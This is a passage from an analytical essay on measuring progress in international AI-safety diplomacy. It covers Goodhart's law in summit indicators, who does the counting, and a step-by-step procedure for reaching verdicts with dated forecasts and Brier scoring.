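These figures measure the length of software tasks, which is only loosely related to danger, and Kinniment and colleagues stress that capability is getting harder to measure. Some agreements also stay relevant longer than others. A rule written around today's models soon becomes outdated, but the institution proposed in September would convene states whenever a model crossed an agreed threshold, however soon that happened. An analyst should therefore judge separately whether diplomacy is speeding up and whether it is keeping pace with AI capability, and expect to be much less sure of the second judgment.

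### How cheaply a host can raise each figure

Once people judge a summit by a number, its host has a reason to raise that number. This is an example of Goodhart's law. FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* gives Strathern's 1997 wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Signatures are an indicator that governments can produce with very little effort. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Canada's Mark Carney to ask for his support on AI controls, and Carney replied "Of course. We're in" within ten minutes. Carney may well have meant it, and Canada also signed the Paris call in November, but a signature obtained in ten minutes isn't enough by itself to tell whether a government is committed or just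 being polite.

The count of supporting countries also changes easily. The September call launched with the support of 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). A day later, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported 21 countries and the European Commission. A country may have joined overnight, or someone may have set aside the Commission's president and counted the other 21 leaders as 21 countries, although two of them are from Finland.

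Private endorsements are even easier to give. In September 2025, MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025) reported that more than 200 prominent figures wanted governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. The campaign's own page, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, now lists over 300, but no government had to do anything for the list to grow.

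The table ranks the main indicators from cheapest to costliest to inflate. The order is a judgement, and neighbouring rows could swap places.

| Indicator | How a government or host could raise it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | Add a trade fair or invite more people | Very low |
| Mentions in speeches | Add a sentence | Very low |
| Signatures | Ask for less in the text | Low |
| Number of commitments | Split promises or add easy ones | Low |
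| Announced funding | Repackage existing money | Low |
| Meetings held | Call officials together more often | Moderate |
| Compliance score | Promise what is already under way | Moderate |
| Joint tests with published results | Give skilled staff months of work | High |
| Money spent and staff employed | Take resources from something else | High |
| New binding duties | Pass a law or ratify a treaty that changes what parties must do | Very high |

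Organisers have less control over which countries sign a statement than over how many do. Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were missing from the September call. Its organisers could have added ten more small countries far more easily than any one of those six.

Indicators based on actions that demand a lot of governments rarely change. An analyst who relied on ratifications of the Council of Europe's AI convention, for example, would have almost no data. Actions that demand little of governments provide more data, but of worse quality. Using both kinds of indicator makes sense, provided readers can tell which is which.

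Some targets are harmless despite Goodhart's law. If the Swiss hosts added dated safety commitments to the Geneva text to impress analysts, there would still be more dated safety commitments. Steering does the most damage when a host can raise a figure without producing any of what it stands for. It therefore helps to announce some indicators in advance and choose a few others at random afterwards from a list published beforehand, so that nobody knows which of these to try to raise.

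### Who does the counting

The organisations with the best access to a diplomatic process often run it, pay for it or study it for a living. Their figures can be biased even if they falsify nothing. Suppose governments keep five of ten promises. If officials publicise all five successes but only two of the failures, a careful reader of their announcements will find a success rate of 71% instead of 50%.

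The date of an assessment can show a habit of judging favourably. Kirton, who has spent much of his career studying the G7, called the leaders' session with AI executives at Évian "highly significant" in a piece dated 16 June, the day before the summit ended, and he wrote about the session in the future tense. His group's compliance scores deserve more trust than this kind of praise because readers can check them.

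Readers should know who funds a source, though funding alone proves little. Tanner and colleagues work with the Brookings Institution, which discloses that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are unrestricted donors and says they have no influence on the findings. Executives from Meta and Google DeepMind attended the Évian lunch that the commentary describes. The commentary is fairly unenthusiastic about what the summer's meetings achieved, so it shows no obvious sign of bias.

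A bigger problem arises when the organisation under review can remove evidence. METR's evaluators report in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers which kinds of evidence were missing. Assessments of summit promises should meet at least that standard. If a government could edit a progress report before publication, the report should disclose what the government removed.

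Critics also have incentives to exaggerate. Campaigners for tougher rules need people to believe that governments are failing, and a commentator gets more readers with "vanished" than with "fell slightly". Statements that go against the speaker's interest are the most useful. The UN Dialogue's organisers, for example, presumably wanted to report that governments put safety first, so their finding that governments didn't is easier to believe.

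### A procedure for the verdict

An analyst can put all of this into practice on two pages:

1. Copy the claim, main indicator and comparison periods from the recording sheet completed before counting.
2. List the costly indicators in one table and the cheap ones in another. For each, give the direction, the size of the change, the number of events behind it and who did the counting.
3. Give the costly table more weight, and don't add up either table.
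4. Report any disagreement between indicators in the first sentence of the verdict, instead of averaging it away.
5. List the outside shocks during the period, and say how much of the change they could explain.
6. State confidence as a percentage, along with the result that would change it most.
7. Add at least one forecast with a date, a source to check and a rule for what counts.

For the invented case above, the verdict might read:

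Signatures more than doubled, but there were fewer safety commitments and joint tests, so momentum on safety probably fell (65% confidence). Joint tests, the only indicator that takes substantial effort to produce, fell only slightly, and a new joint test in the next three months would reverse this conclusion.

The percentage is a judgement, so two careful people may differ by 10 or 15 points. It is still more informative than "momentum is fading", which could mean anything from 55% to 99%. With so few summits, confidence above about 80% is justified only when several hard-to-fake indicators, counted by different organisations, agree.

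Forecasts make it possible to find out later whether the confidence was justified. A good one concerns an event that optimists and pessimists expect to different degrees. The signatories of the Paris call agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. That suggests a forecast:

> By 21 June 2027, a public repository set up under the Paris call will contain evaluation results from at least two signatories. An empty website or a launch announcement doesn't count.

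Suppose someone who thinks momentum is real gives the repository a 60% chance of appearing, and someone who doesn't gives it 15%. If it appears, a reader who started out undecided between them should become 80% confident that the optimist is right, because 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80. If it doesn't, that confidence should fall to 32%, because 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.85) = 0.32. The repository appearing would be stronger evidence than it not appearing, since even the optimist expected a fair chance of delay.

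One forecast can't show whether an analyst is any good, because it could be right by luck. It is better to make several and score each by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, so an analyst whose average is above 0.25 would have done better by answering 50% every time.

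Some suitable deadlines for forecasts already exist. The red-lines campaign set a deadline of 31 December 2026. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency, Stanciuc reports. A forecast of whether he succeeds needs a stricter rule than most for what counts as an agreement, because he could announce a G20 text that only praises innovation and trust and contains no commitments on severe harm.
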